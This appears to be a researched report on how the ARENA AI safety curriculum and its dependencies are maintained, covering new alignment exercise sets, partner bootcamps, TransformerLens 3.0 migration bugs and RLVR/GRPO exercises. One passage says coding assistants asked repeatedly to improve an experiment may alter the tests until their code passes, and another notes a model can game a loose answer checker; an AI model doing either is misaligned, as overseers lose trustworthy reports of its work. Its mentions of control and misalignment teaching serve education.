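ARENA announced eight sets in the title of its announcement but listed only seven at the top, leaving out the science of misalignment, which it described further down. In its report on the seventh cohort, ARENA also calls the fourth Alignment Science set "LLM Psychology & Thought Anchors", although Thought Anchors is the study behind the third. Because of small slips like these, anyone comparing two versions of the curriculum would do better to go by the section numbers in the repository than by the titles.

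The new material clearly follows McDougall's method. The activation oracles set stays close to the notebook that researchers published with the technique, but participants also build the main function themselves, starting from the underlying model, and use an oracle to compare an ordinary model with a misaligned one. In the emergent misalignment set, participants receive a failed experiment and have to find out why it failed. McDougall included such tasks partly because of how coding assistants behave. An assistant can write a decent first version of an experiment very quickly, but if asked repeatedly to improve it, the assistant may alter the tests until its code passes.

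ARENA borrowed the name of the new chapter from Anthropic's alignment science blog, and three of the five sets draw directly on work published there. This saves time, since the research is recent and comes from a team that hires people with these skills. But it also gives one company's choices about what to study and publish a large influence over what ARENA's participants practice. A maintainer could balance this by basing the next few sets on research from elsewhere. ARENA has already done some of this. The shutdown experiments, for instance, come from Palisade Research, an independent group.

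David Quarel wrote new material on RLVR for the reinforcement learning week, and James Hindmarch wrote exercises on AI control for the evaluation week. Both were ready for the eighth cohort, which began on May 25. ARENA had also planned case studies in evaluation for that cohort, but they may have been late, since its report on the cohort doesn't list them among the main additions. They are among the topics for the ninth cohort, along with LoRA, a way to retrain a large model with less computation by adjusting a small number of extra values, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question.

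The eighth cohort liked the additions, which were the biggest expansion in ARENA's history. Participants particularly praised the Alignment Science exercises and the control material, though some of the sets took longer than a day. Within a few months of the expansion, they were also asking for subjects that ARENA doesn't yet cover or covers only briefly, including red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), jailbreaks and ways of working with coding agents.

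### Making a set easier to replace

McDougall designed the new exercise sets to depend on each other as little as possible. He recommends that participants first build a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and says that some sets are easier after the introduction to interpretability. Otherwise, participants can start anywhere. This makes the curriculum easier to maintain. If researchers stop working on persona vectors, for example, ARENA can drop that set without rewriting the others.

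The sets aren't completely independent, however. The activation oracles exercises load models from the emergent misalignment research, so changing one set could affect the other. ARENA also tells applicants to the full program that its material is interconnected and that they can skip only the first week. This doesn't conflict with McDougall's advice if ARENA is referring to whole weeks and McDougall to individual sets, but an outside group should still check which models and functions a set uses before removing anything.

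McDougall split one of ARENA's older exercise sets, a very long one on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), into two parts. The first covers single SAEs and how to use them. The second covers circuits, in which features in one part of a model influence features in another, and now leads into attribution graphs. The tools for circuits had changed a lot but the basic idea of an SAE had not, so ARENA can now revise the second part without changing the first.

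The attribution graphs exercises are divided similarly. Participants first write all the code to build a graph themselves, then use circuit-tracer, a library that does it for them. A new release of circuit-tracer could therefore break the second half of the exercises but not the first. This order also makes sense for teaching, because participants already know what the library is doing when they call it.

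Within a set, McDougall orders the material by difficulty rather than publication date. For example, participants study the "assistant axis" before persona vectors, although the persona vectors research came out first. The assistant axis is a direction in a model's internal activations that separates its usual helpful character from more fanciful ones. Participants start with it because it is simpler and they can reuse what they build later.

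ARENA also replaced its website. The new site generates its pages from the exercise files in the repository, so authors don't have to correct the same error in two places. The repository kept its address and file layout, so other programs don't have to rewrite their instructions. The site also has a planner that turns a learner's preferences into a daily schedule. Learners can ask a language model about the material on the site, or download the material to use with another model.

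ARENA no longer updates its old pages, which ran on a service called Streamlit, but keeps them online so that existing links still work. This is better than breaking the links in hundreds of study guides and forum posts, but someone who follows an old link may spend a day on an exercise that ARENA has since corrected, with no sign that the page is out of date. A notice at the top of each page, with the date of the last update and a link to the current version, would solve most of the problem.

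### Who writes the material

ARENA has always built on other people's work. In an early report, ARENA traced its curriculum to a deep learning course by Jacob Hilton, a bootcamp run by Redwood Research, and feedback from the first cohort. Most of the first chapter was still based on exercises from the Redwood bootcamp in 2024, and several sections on transformers were based on Nanda's notebooks. Chloe Li updated and extended the function vectors exercise set, and people in ARENA's Slack group reported errors.

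New sets nonetheless come from very few people, most of whom have other duties. McDougall, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote all eight sets in the February expansion. Hindmarch leads the program and Quarel is its head teaching assistant, so both are busiest while a cohort is in session, which is also when participants find the faults. When McDougall released his sets, he said he would not write any more in the short to medium term. He hoped someone else would write one on training model organisms, perhaps based on a model Anthropic had released. Participants in the eighth cohort were still asking for material on model organisms that summer.

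ARENA hoped to hire a full-time content developer in 2026 to turn new research into exercises, but it doesn't appear to have announced one. The only staff it advertised for in its call for the ninth cohort were teaching assistants, and its September report on the eighth cohort doesn't mention a content developer. In that report, ARENA says only that it will weigh participants' requests against its existing commitments. It may have hired someone without announcing it. The report on the ninth cohort may clarify this, and could come early in 2027 if it takes as long as the last one.

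Until then, updates to the curriculum probably depend on when a few people have time. This can work well, as it did in February, because one author who knows the field can write a coherent chapter quickly. But the curriculum then tends to grow in large, irregular bursts, with little routine maintenance in between. A full-time developer could spend part of every week on small corrections, which are harder to fit around another job than a single weekend of work. If ARENA can't fill the post, it could assign each exercise set to a named person who has recently taught it and agrees to run it from start to finish before every cohort.

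### Programs that reuse ARENA's exercises

A change to ARENA's material also affects programs that ARENA doesn't run. Some of them teach it in two weeks and others over several months, so each has to choose which parts to use and choose again when the material changes.

The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) runs a two-week bootcamp called ARBOx. In an earlier syllabus, described in OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford*, participants built a small version of GPT-2, replicated a paper or two, such as the one on name completion, and had a short introduction to reinforcement learning. For the bootcamp that began on June 28, 2026, OAISI planned a compressed version of the ARENA syllabus. It kept the small GPT-2 and the introduction to reinforcement learning, but its example of a paper to replicate was now on emergent misalignment, for which ARENA had released exercises only four months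 earlier. It also added steering vectors, which are sets of values added inside a model to push its behavior in a chosen direction. Because the bootcamp is only two weeks long, OAISI could update it by changing one or two items, while ARENA has room to keep the name-completion paper and add the new work.

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) is a part-time Asia-Pacific program, held over 14 Saturdays, for people who can't leave their jobs or studies. According to TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline*, the 2025 pilot in Sydney and Melbourne used ARENA's material with permission and covered about one ARENA day a week. At that pace, the five-week ARENA course would have taken 25 weeks, so the organizers left out reinforcement learning, which several participants then asked for. The organizers also concluded that removing the least useful programming problems would help.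 Participants had the most trouble in week 8, on a small model that plays the board game Othello.

When ARENA adds a set, a part-time program like this has to find another Saturday or two to teach it, or leave it out. In 2026, TARA again taught selected sections, and this time its list of subjects included reinforcement learning. The program hadn't been lengthened, so the organizers presumably shortened or dropped something else.

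The timing was also awkward. TARA's first round of 2026 opened with an icebreaker on March 7, six days after McDougall planned to merge his new sets, and the first full session was a week later. TARA required its teaching assistants to have completed most or all of the ARENA curriculum, but applications closed on January 23, before ARENA had finished the expansion. An applicant could have met the requirement without seeing most of the new material. Each assistant would support about 26 people in two cities by video, so TARA had good reason to stay with the older exercises for that round. By August, TARA was hiring for a second round, for which it was considering twelve cities, and *Zac Broeren's quick takes* lists the same requirement. "Most of the ARENA curriculum" now covers more than it did in January, so a program that hires on this basis should ask applicants which sets they have done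 and when.

Organizers in Finland kept ARENA's exercises largely unchanged and added material around them. *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* describes their 2025 program for 12 people, with five weeks of remote study based on ARENA and a week of in-person projects. The organizers considered ARENA's material excellent but very heavy, and participants said they sometimes got lost or found specific parts confusing. One organizer, who had been admitted to ARENA's fifth cohort, wrote a guide that explained the purpose of each part and warned of common mistakes. He also agreed on a smaller selection of exercises with part-time participants. After each chapter, participants had a day to catch up and discuss two short readings on wider questions of strategy.

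The organizers also expanded one of ARENA's evaluation exercises. In the original, participants spend 40 to 60 minutes linking a property of a model to a way it could cause harm. The Finnish version lasted two hours and started from the harm. Participants wrote a story in which AI goes badly wrong, commented on each other's stories and revised their own. They then looked for actions that could have changed the outcome, and defined up to three properties that an evaluation could have measured in time. This exercise needs no code from ARENA, so the Finnish organizers could keep using it even if ARENA rewrote its whole evaluation chapter. Changes to ARENA are more likely to make the study guide outdated, because its advice refers to particular exercises.

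Some programs borrow infrastructure as well as notebooks. The Finnish bootcamp used ARENA's system for renting remote computers, which participants liked. However, one organizer was prepaying for the machines with his own money, and the balance ran out overnight during the project week. Several people lost running experiments and some data. The rental company offered automatic payments, but he hadn't noticed the setting. Anyone who adopts a system like this should run it for a few days before participants arrive, because testing only the exercises would not have exposed the problem.

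A program can copy ARENA's repository at a particular date and keep using that copy. This is usually the safest choice during a cohort taught by volunteers, since no exercise changes halfway through, but the program also misses ARENA's corrections. Between cohorts, its organizers can compare their copy with the current version, take the corrections, and adopt a new exercise set only after one of their teachers has worked through it. They should also send their findings to ARENA. TARA's view that some problems were not worth the time, for example, came from people who had a whole week to absorb each day's material, and ARENA can't easily get that feedback from its own full-time cohorts.

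## Repairing exercises when software libraries change

ARENA's interpretability exercises use TransformerLens, a library for placing hooks in language models, so a change to the library can affect several days of the course. The largest change so far was TransformerLens 3.0, released on April 17, 2026, five weeks before ARENA's eighth cohort started. It introduced a new way to load models and began to phase out the old one. Old notebooks mostly keep working under the new version. Updating them is riskier, because replacing the line that loads the model can make a correct exercise give wrong answers without an error message.

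### Why TransformerLens changed its design

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. In its documentation, he recalls being frustrated that open tools helped people use or train models but rarely helped them look inside. People usually download open models through Hugging Face's Transformers library. The first two versions of TransformerLens loaded each model's weights (its learned numbers) into their own implementation of a language model, called `HookedTransformer`, instead of running Hugging Face's code. The hooks were in the same places for every model, so an exercise for one model needed few changes to work on another.

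The drawback was that somebody had to reimplement every new type of model inside the library. In 2024, soon after he took over as the main maintainer, Meyer wrote in *TransformerLens 2.0* that missing models were one of users' most common complaints. His successor, Larson (2026), wrote in *TransformerLens 3.0* that adding models had been the biggest difficulty of the first two versions, because support lagged behind the field and requests kept piling up.

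The reimplementations could also differ from the originals. According to the notes for version 2.9.0, which Safety CLI reproduces, that version made several models behave more like they do in Transformers. The notes also list a fix for the Bloom models, which had given "weird outputs" under one setting. Students whose course used one of these models before version 2.9.0 were studying a model slightly different from the original.

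Version 3.0 instead runs Hugging Face's own model and wraps hooks around it, using a new class called `TransformerBridge`. Each type of model has an adapter, code that records which parts of the Hugging Face model handle attention, normalization and so on. The bridge uses this record to put the same kinds of hook in every model. Contributors now write an adapter instead of rebuilding the model, and a test suite compares the wrapped model's outputs with the original's. Meyer had listed a wrapper like this among several ideas in 2024, though he doubted any of them would be the final answer.

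Larson reported that TransformerLens supported 48 architectures and 9,000 models at release, up from about two dozen model families at the time of version 2.0. By about August, TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* reported more than 140 families and 15,000 models. Course authors who want to use a recent model are now much less likely to find that the library can't load it.

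### What a maintainer has to change

In its migration guide, TransformerLens describes five changes that are likely to affect a course.

| What changes | Old exercise | Updated exercise | If nobody updates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading call | `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained` | `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers` | Works throughout 3.x |
| Model names | `gpt2` | `openai-community/gpt2` | Works on the bridge, with a warning |
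| Hook names | `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` | `blocks.0.hook_in` | Usually works through an alias |
| Loading options | `n_devices`, `move_to_device`, `first_n_layers`, `n_ctx` | No direct replacement at release | The new loading call doesn't accept them |
| Weight processing | Automatic | `enable_compatibility_mode()` | The code runs but may give wrong answers |

Much of the library stays the same. The functions for converting text to tokens, generating text, running a model with hooks and saving its internal values work as before, and the attention weights keep their names and shapes. An exercise that relies on just these features may need only a new loading call. Version 3.0 also removed the `move_model` option and the `cache_all` function, but Meyer had warned about both in 2024.

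The documentation is inconsistent about old hook names. According to the migration guide, they still work unchanged on the bridge, but TransformerLens' *The Hook System* says compatibility mode makes them available. A maintainer can avoid the question by calling `enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True)`, which turns on the old names without changing the weights. Exercises that select hooks by pattern, such as every name ending in `resid_pre`, need particular care because, while a misspelled name usually causes an error, a pattern that matches nothing may return an empty result.

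The missing loading options mostly affect exercises on larger models, since `n_devices` spreads a model across several graphics processors. In April, Larson had not yet decided how the bridge should do this. Contributors added code and tests for it over the summer, so a maintainer who needs the feature can try the latest release before looking for a workaround.

The old interface has no fixed removal date. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* says that `HookedTransformer` will work throughout 3.x and be removed in the next major version. The short model names will be removed at the same time, and Larson considers the old hook names candidates for removal in 4.0. He listed removing `HookedTransformer` among his goals for the year after April 2026, but said he would tell users once the decision was official. In the meantime, he told users to expect frequent 3.x releases that fix bugs as people report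 them. The old class was still in the code around August. ARENA can reasonably plan to finish moving its exercises by spring 2027, but should check the list of releases before each cohort in case 4.0 arrives sooner.

### A wrong answer with no error message

Direct logit attribution is a way to divide a model's score for a possible next word among the parts of the model that produced it. Participants in ARENA's name-completion set use it to find out which parts favor the right name. The model calculates each score from its final internal values, which first go through layer normalization. This step subtracts the mean of the values, divides by a scale $s$ that measures their spread, and multiplies each coordinate $i$ by a learned gain $g_i$. (It also adds a learned bias, which is zero in the example below.) Suppose that one part of the model adds $c$ to the final values, and that $u$ is the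 output direction for a word. That part then contributes

$$\sum_i u_i \, g_i \, \frac{c_i - \bar{c}}{s}$$

to the word's score, where $\bar{c}$ is the mean of $c$.

Take a model with only two coordinates, where $c = (1, -1)$, $s = 1$, $g = (2, 0.5)$ and $u = (1, 1)$. The mean of $c$ is already zero, so the true contribution is

$$1 \times 2 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5 \times (-1) = 1.5$$

When `HookedTransformer` loads a model, it folds the gain $g$ into the output directions by multiplication, so it stores the direction $(1, 1)$ as $(2, 0.5)$. A line of exercise code that omits $g$ can therefore still get $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$. `TransformerBridge` keeps the original direction, so the same line gives $1 - 1 = 0$.

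A participant would conclude that this part of the model has no effect on the word, even though it makes the word more likely. The error can also reverse the sign. With an output direction of $(1, 2)$, the true contribution would be $2 - 1 = 1$, but the old code would return $1 - 2 = -1$.

This error appears when someone switches to the new loading call without changing the rest of the notebook. Installing version 3.0 alone doesn't cause it, because `HookedTransformer` still folds the gain. The error is easy to miss at first because folding moves the gain from one step of the calculation to the next without changing what a standard model such as GPT-2 predicts. The model still completes the sentence with the right name, and exercises that swap internal values between two sentences should still give the same results. Only calculations that read the weights or internal values directly are affected,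 and the name-completion set includes both kinds of exercise.

The quickest repair is to call `enable_compatibility_mode()` immediately after loading the model. This restores the old processing, and the exercise gives 1.5 again. Alternatively, the exercise can include the full calculation:

```python
centered = component - component.mean()
contribution = (centered / scale * gain) @ direction
```

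The scale has to be computed from the sum of all the final values, because the model normalizes that sum rather than each part separately. A maintainer should choose one repair and apply it throughout. If the weights already contain the gain and the exercise multiplies by it again, the answer becomes $2 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 3.75$.

The line that subtracts the mean is needed because `HookedTransformer` also adjusts the weights so that each part's output has a mean of zero, and the bridge doesn't do this by default. The same part might therefore produce $(3, 1)$, which has a mean of 2, instead of $(1, -1)$. Old code would give $3 + 1 = 4$. Someone who applied the gain but didn't subtract the mean would get $2 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 6.5$.

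The old class also shifts the scores of all possible words so that they average zero. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 become 2, 0 and −2, which give exactly the same probabilities. Raw scores in the old and new notebooks will therefore differ even when everything is correct, so a maintainer should compare probabilities, or the difference between two words' scores.

### A test that catches the error

Many obvious tests would not catch the missing gain, because the output has the right shape and the model predicts the right word. A test that compares a participant's function with the course's own solution will also pass, because both now return 0.

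A better test uses the fact that the contributions of all the parts, plus the constant term from the biases, must add up to the score that the model actually gives the word:

$$\sum_k \text{contribution}_k + \text{constant} = \text{score}$$

In the small example, the test can use $(1, -1)$ as the only part and zero as the constant. The model's score is 1.5 and the exercise's total is 0, so the test fails. On a real model, the maintainer would run a sentence through it, add up the contributions and check that the total matches the model's score, allowing a tiny difference for rounding. The gains must not all be 1, because the test would then pass even if the exercise ignored them. Participants could write this test themselves, since it also shows them what the method is supposed to do.

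Compatibility mode needs a test too. In the summer of 2026, the TransformerLens project tried it on Trinity-Nano-Preview, a recent open model. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 2.34 to 10.87. The probability it gave the correct next token fell, on average, from about 1 in 10 to about 1 in 53,000. This type of model has extra normalization steps after its main calculations, and folding does not work with them. The project's other checks had passed, as had an earlier test on a tiny, randomly initialized model. The tiny model probably passed because an untrained model's gains all start at 1, so folding them could not cause an error.

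The project turned off folding for that type of model and found two more problems. Models in the GLM family crashed in compatibility mode. StarCoder2, a family of coding models, gave probabilities with an error just above the allowed limit. The standard checks had missed both problems because the only ones that used compatibility mode needed the old class for comparison, and the project had run the checks without it.

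None of this is likely to affect an exercise on GPT-2, the standard model for beginners. For a newer model, a maintainer should run the same few sentences through it with compatibility mode off and then on, and compare the probabilities. If they differ noticeably, the exercise should use the original weights and include the full calculation.

### Pin, keep the old class, migrate or teach the method first

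Version pinning is the best choice for a cohort that is about to start or already under way. It takes a few minutes and keeps the exercises as their authors tested them, but the pin has to be exact. When Meyer released version 2.0, he promised that code would keep working through every later 2.x release. Version 1 offered no such guarantee, and a project written for 1.0 might have needed changes to run on 1.17. The 2.x promise covers names and functions, but bug fixes can still change outputs, as version 2.9.0 did for several models without breaking anyone's code.

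A version requirement such as `transformer_lens~=2.0` accepts any 2.x release, so the code should keep running, but its results may stop matching the answers in the notebook. piwheels' *transformer-lens* page lists about 25 releases between June 2024 and June 2025, or about one every two weeks. If a notebook prints expected numbers, the maintainer should pin a single version, such as `==2.16.1`, and do the same for Transformers and PyTorch, the library that runs the calculations.

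Pins become a problem over time. The course can't use models that the old release doesn't support, participants learn names that will soon disappear, and eventually the old versions may not install on a new machine. Each pin should have a review date.

Maintainers who need more time to migrate exercises can keep using `HookedTransformer` under version 3.x, which the project calls a compatibility layer. The project sets no deadline for people whose notebooks run and who don't need newer models. The name-completion set fits this description, since it studies a small, old model whose behavior researchers have already described. However, version 4.0 will remove the old class, and every exercise that still uses it will then need updating at once.

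Migration makes sense for new exercise sets, for sets that need a recent model, and for anything the course expects to keep after 4.0. It is safest to make one change at a time:

1. Run the solutions on the old version and save the important results for a few fixed sentences.
2. Change the loading call, turn on compatibility mode and check that the results match.
3. Replace the old model and hook names, and check again.
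4. Decide whether the exercise still needs the old weight processing.

If a number changes, the maintainer then knows which step caused it.

The last decision, whether to use the original or the processed weights, depends on what participants will do afterwards. The original weights match what they will see in other tools, while the processed weights shorten the arithmetic.

The remaining option is to teach the method before the library. ARENA's attribution graph exercises do this by leaving circuit-tracer until the second half. Participants who have already written the calculation themselves are more likely to notice when a library's result is wrong. The same approach would work for layer normalization, where participants could do the two-coordinate example on paper, then load a real model and look for its gains. This takes time from other topics, so it suits ideas that participants will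 need whichever library they use.

### Finding out which versions ARENA uses

ARENA did not name the library versions when it announced its new exercise sets in February 2026. The planned merge date was nearly seven weeks before TransformerLens 3.0 came out, so the exercises' author probably tested them on TransformerLens 2.x. ARENA may have updated them since.

The reliable place to check library versions is the requirements file in the copy of the repository that a program will teach from. An entry with `==` fixes one version. An entry with `>=`, or with no number, lets a new machine install the newest version, so two participants who set up their computers a month apart could have different library versions. A notebook can also install packages itself and override the file, so the first cell of each notebook should print the versions of Python, PyTorch, Transformers and TransformerLens.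 Participants can then include this output when they report a fault, and a teaching assistant can see whether two people are running the same versions.

### Other libraries and Colab

Because TransformerBridge runs Hugging Face's code, changes to Transformers now affect TransformerLens more directly. The project had to adjust its code and notebooks for Transformers 5, which changed how the library turns tokens back into text, among other things. It later had to correct the names of some layers for version 5.13. The old design had more bugs of its own, but it partly protected exercises from such changes.

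Transformers also changes quickly. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records three releases between October 26 and 29. Version 5.21.0 included several changes that Hugging Face marked as breaking and raised the minimum Python version to 3.11. Version 5.21.1 fixed a bug that had stopped another tool from loading some models, and 5.22.0 contained another breaking change. Most of these changes affect people who run very large models on many processors, not someone working through a notebook. But since breaking changes can arrive within version 5, pinning only the first number is not enough.

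nnsight, the library in ARENA's function vectors exercises, has a similar weakness because it gives participants access to the original model's parts. Suppose that a layer returns a package whose first item is its internal values, and that an exercise selects them with `output[0]`. If a new release returns the values directly, `output[0]` selects the first sentence in the batch instead, and the code may keep running. Transformers 5 made a change of this type to one family of models, and TransformerLens had to adapt. An exercise can guard against it by checking that the values have the expected number of dimensions. Authors should also pin nnsight and Transformers together. One demo on Hugging Face does so, with nnsight 0.3.6, Transformers 4.44.2 and PyTorch 2.4.1.

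TransformerLens briefly had its own class for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but version 2.0 removed it in favor of SAELens, a library for training and studying them. SAELens has itself changed quickly. According to piwheels' *sae-lens*, version 5.11.0 came out on July 12, 2025, version 6.0.0 on July 14, and version 6.3.0 four days later. A participant who installed the library on that Sunday could have had a different major version from one who installed it on Monday evening. The first test release of version 6 had come out in April, 11 weeks before the full release. A maintainer who tries such test releases can find problems before participants do.

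People who study alone often use Google Colab, which runs notebooks on Google's computers with many libraries already installed. Google updates those libraries for everyone, so a notebook can stop working even though nobody has edited it. Google Colab's *Release notes* (2025) list six rounds of upgrades between January and August of that year. The April round moved NumPy, the standard library for numerical work, from version 1.26 to 2.0. The August round moved Python to 3.12, PyTorch from 2.6 to 2.8, and a popular library for loading datasets from 2.14 to 4.0. Pins in the notebook keep the library versions constant but not the Python version, so the maintainer should run each notebook on a fresh Colab machine before a cohort, as well as on the program's own computers.

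### When a model disappears

ARENA's exercises on evaluations and agents send requests to models on companies' servers, so pinning versions can't help when a provider retires a model. Changing the model's name in the code may take a minute if every exercise reads it from one settings file, but checking that the lesson still works takes longer.

For example, an exercise might ask participants to observe a behavior that the old model showed in 20% of runs. If the new model does the same, the chance of seeing no examples in five runs is

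$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

A maintainer who runs the exercise only five times could easily conclude that the behavior has gone. With 20 runs, the chance of this mistake falls to about 1%. It makes sense to choose the number of runs before testing and to record how often the behavior appears, so that the next maintainer can compare results.

The course can also save the old model's responses while the model is still available. Participants can then practice analyzing real results after it is gone, though they can't try new prompts on it. If an exercise depends on the exact behavior of one model, an open model that participants download is a safer choice.

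Models that exercises download can also disappear. In October 2026, Hugging Face's developers turned off some of their own tests because the model files they used no longer existed. Where the license allows it, a program should keep its own copy of any model that an exercise needs. Some models, including Llama and Gemma, require an access token, so organizers should ask participants to set one up before the first day.

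### Who maintains the library

Courses depend on TransformerLens, but very few people maintain it. Meyer, a software engineer, became the main maintainer in April 2024, at first part-time. In his first month, he and other contributors dealt with all the proposed changes that had been waiting a long time for a reply. In 2025, he used Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects, to request $10,000 for two months of his own work on TransformerBridge and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. A total of $30,000 would have covered Meyer for the rest of the year.

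Nanda paid for the first two months, and disclosed that he had created TransformerLens and that some of his projects would benefit. McDougall wrote in support that the library had been invaluable in creating ARENA. Meyer later reported that he had funding for full-time work until the end of the year. He maintained one of the main tools for interpretability research and had asked for $5,000 a month, less than the stipend of about $6,900 a month that a MATS fellow receives while learning to do that research.

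Meyer then needed to step back, and Jonah Larson took over in February 2026, about ten weeks before the 3.0 release. The handover went well, partly because the two had worked together before and Larson had been contributing since the previous fall. Meyer also stayed available to answer questions. Without that overlap, the release could have been much later or the project could have stalled with the new design half finished. Larson did not mention in his announcement how he is paid.

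AI tools now do part of the work. Larson planned to have Claude, Anthropic's model, draft adapters for new types of model. By the summer, the project had used Claude Fable 5 to add dozens of them, uncovering several older bugs in the process. One bug left a training setting switched on, so some models could give different answers each time they ran. Using AI tools makes it easier for a small team to keep up with new models, but someone still has to review the code and decide what to test.

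Courses also have more libraries to choose from than before. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) announced interp-engine, a library from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring what happens inside models. It offers 34 standard hook points. Its developers compared its outputs with those of other libraries for more than 50 models, found several wrong outputs in the other libraries, and helped to fix them. Moving a whole course to a library that is only a few months old would replace one dependence with another, but a maintainer could still use it to check results that look suspicious.

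ARENA can also make problems less likely by helping the maintainers of TransformerLens. Larson has asked to hear from anyone moving a large project to version 3, and treats anything that worked on 2.x but fails on 3.x as a bug. ARENA's solutions would make a good test because they use many parts of the library and the TransformerLens documentation recommends them to beginners. ARENA could run them automatically against the development version every week and report any changed results. ARENA would then learn of problems before a release, and the maintainers could fix each one once for every course that uses the library.

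## Updating lessons for reasoning models and agents

Courses needed new exercises for reasoning models and agents, not just library repairs to existing ones, because developers train these systems differently and their behavior can unfold over thousands of words or dozens of actions. BlueDot redesigned its courses after o3, while ARENA kept its weekly structure and added to it. ARENA's eighth cohort was the first to study most of the new material.

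| Lesson | Older exercise | Newer exercise | What the newer one still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Train a model on a learned reward (RLHF) | Train a model on answers that a program checks (RLVR) | Policy gradients and PPO's limit on large updates |
| Interpretability | Find the parts of a model that supply the right name | Find the sentences in a model's reasoning that change its answer | Attention and hooks |
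| Evaluation | Write and run multiple-choice questions | Build an AI investigator that tests another model | A clear threat, a baseline and enough runs |

### Training on answers that a program can check

In January 2026, the topics in ARENA's reinforcement learning week included policy gradients, PPO, deep Q-learning and RLHF. ARENA's list for the eighth cohort has all the same topics plus RLVR. Keeping most of the older topics is defensible because RLVR reuses so much of that material.

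RLHF and RLVR differ mainly in who or what grades the answer. Calvin University's *Training from Rollouts* (2026), a class handout, says that RLHF captures tone, fluency and helpfulness, but warns that people may prefer a confident wrong answer to a messy correct one. RLHF also needs new human judgments for every new kind of task. A program that checks arithmetic avoids both problems, but it can't judge whether an apology sounds sincere, so developers use both methods. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reasoning models trained with a large amount of RLVR still go through a large amount of RLHF. A course that taught only one of them would therefore leave out a large part of current practice.

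Both usually rely on policy gradients. The model produces an answer $y$ to a question $x$, and training changes the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of that answer. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the answer did than expected. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely.

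One lucky answer could push the weights too far, so PPO (proximal policy optimization) limits each step. For each token, or piece of a word, PPO takes the ratio $\rho$ of its new probability to its old one and maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

where the clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Suppose that $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token's probability has risen from 0.30 to 0.45, so $\rho = 1.5$. If $A = 1$, the formula gives 1.2, and the model gains nothing by raising the probability further. If $A = -1$, it gives −1.5, so training still pushes the probability back down. A participant who forgets the minimum and writes only the clipped half will get −1.2 in the second case. That value stays constant as the probability changes, so the model can't undo its mistake. The code runs either way, and a test with a negative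 advantage is the easiest way to catch the error.

PPO also needs an estimate of how well the model was expected to do. In the usual version of RLHF, a second network called a critic supplies it. Oakland University's *GRPO*, an interactive demonstration, counts four models in this setup: the one in training, the critic, the reward model and a reference copy that discourages the first from drifting too far. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which ARENA lists for its ninth cohort, does without the critic. The model answers the same question several times, and the group's average serves as the expectation:

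$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. In *GRPO++*, Wolfe calls GRPO the most common optimizer for training reasoning models.

Suppose a model answers "What is 24 × 17?" four times, and only the first and last answers are 408. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5, and because every reward is 0.5 away from it, the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are

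$$\frac{1-0.5}{0.5},\quad \frac{0-0.5}{0.5},\quad \frac{0-0.5}{0.5},\quad \frac{1-0.5}{0.5} \;=\; +1,\; -1,\; -1,\; +1$$

Training then makes every token in the two correct answers more likely and every token in the other two less likely, within PPO's limits. If only the first answer had been right, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and each of the others' about −0.58, so a correct answer gets more weight when few answers are correct.

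A participant can do all this correctly and still get a different answer from the notebook's. By default, PyTorch's standard deviation function divides by $n-1$, which gives 0.577 for this group and advantages of ±0.87. The difference hardly matters for training, but it would make the participant's answer fail a strict test, so the exercise should specify which divisor to use.

If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. When a model gets a question right with probability $p$, this happens in a group of four with probability

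$$p^4 + (1-p)^4$$

The share of uniform groups is 12.5% at $p = 0.5$ but 81% at $p = 0.95$. A maintainer who replaces an old practice model with a stronger one can therefore get a flat training curve even though the code is fine, because the sums have become too easy. The maintainer can check the new model's success rate before the cohort starts and choose questions that it gets right about half the time. Oakland's demonstration also includes a switch for dynamic sampling, a later fix that discards uniform groups and draws new questions.

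Participants also have to write the checker, and it's easy to write a bad one. A program that looks for "408" anywhere in the text will reward "398, or possibly 408", so a model in training may learn to list several numbers. A program that accepts only the exact string "408" may reject "408.0". Reading twenty rewarded answers usually reveals either fault.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats PPO, GRPO and the older REINFORCE as members of one policy-gradient family, which supports keeping the theory days as they are. The case for teaching the critic is weaker, since participants need it for PPO but not for GRPO. Deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the value of each possible action, is the clearest example of an older topic that RLVR doesn't use. It may still be worth teaching as general background, but ARENA couldn't justify it as preparation for reasoning models.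 Some participants in the eighth cohort already found the reinforcement learning lectures too condensed.

### Finding the sentences that change an answer

In the example above, the checker does not evaluate the reasoning, so a model can make two errors that cancel out and still receive the full reward. Its written reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to how it reached the answer. ARENA's reasoning model set lets participants test this.

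In ARENA's older name-completion exercises, participants study a single forward pass, which is one run of the text through the model's layers to produce the next token. The same sentence gives the same scores each time, so participants can change one internal value and measure the effect.

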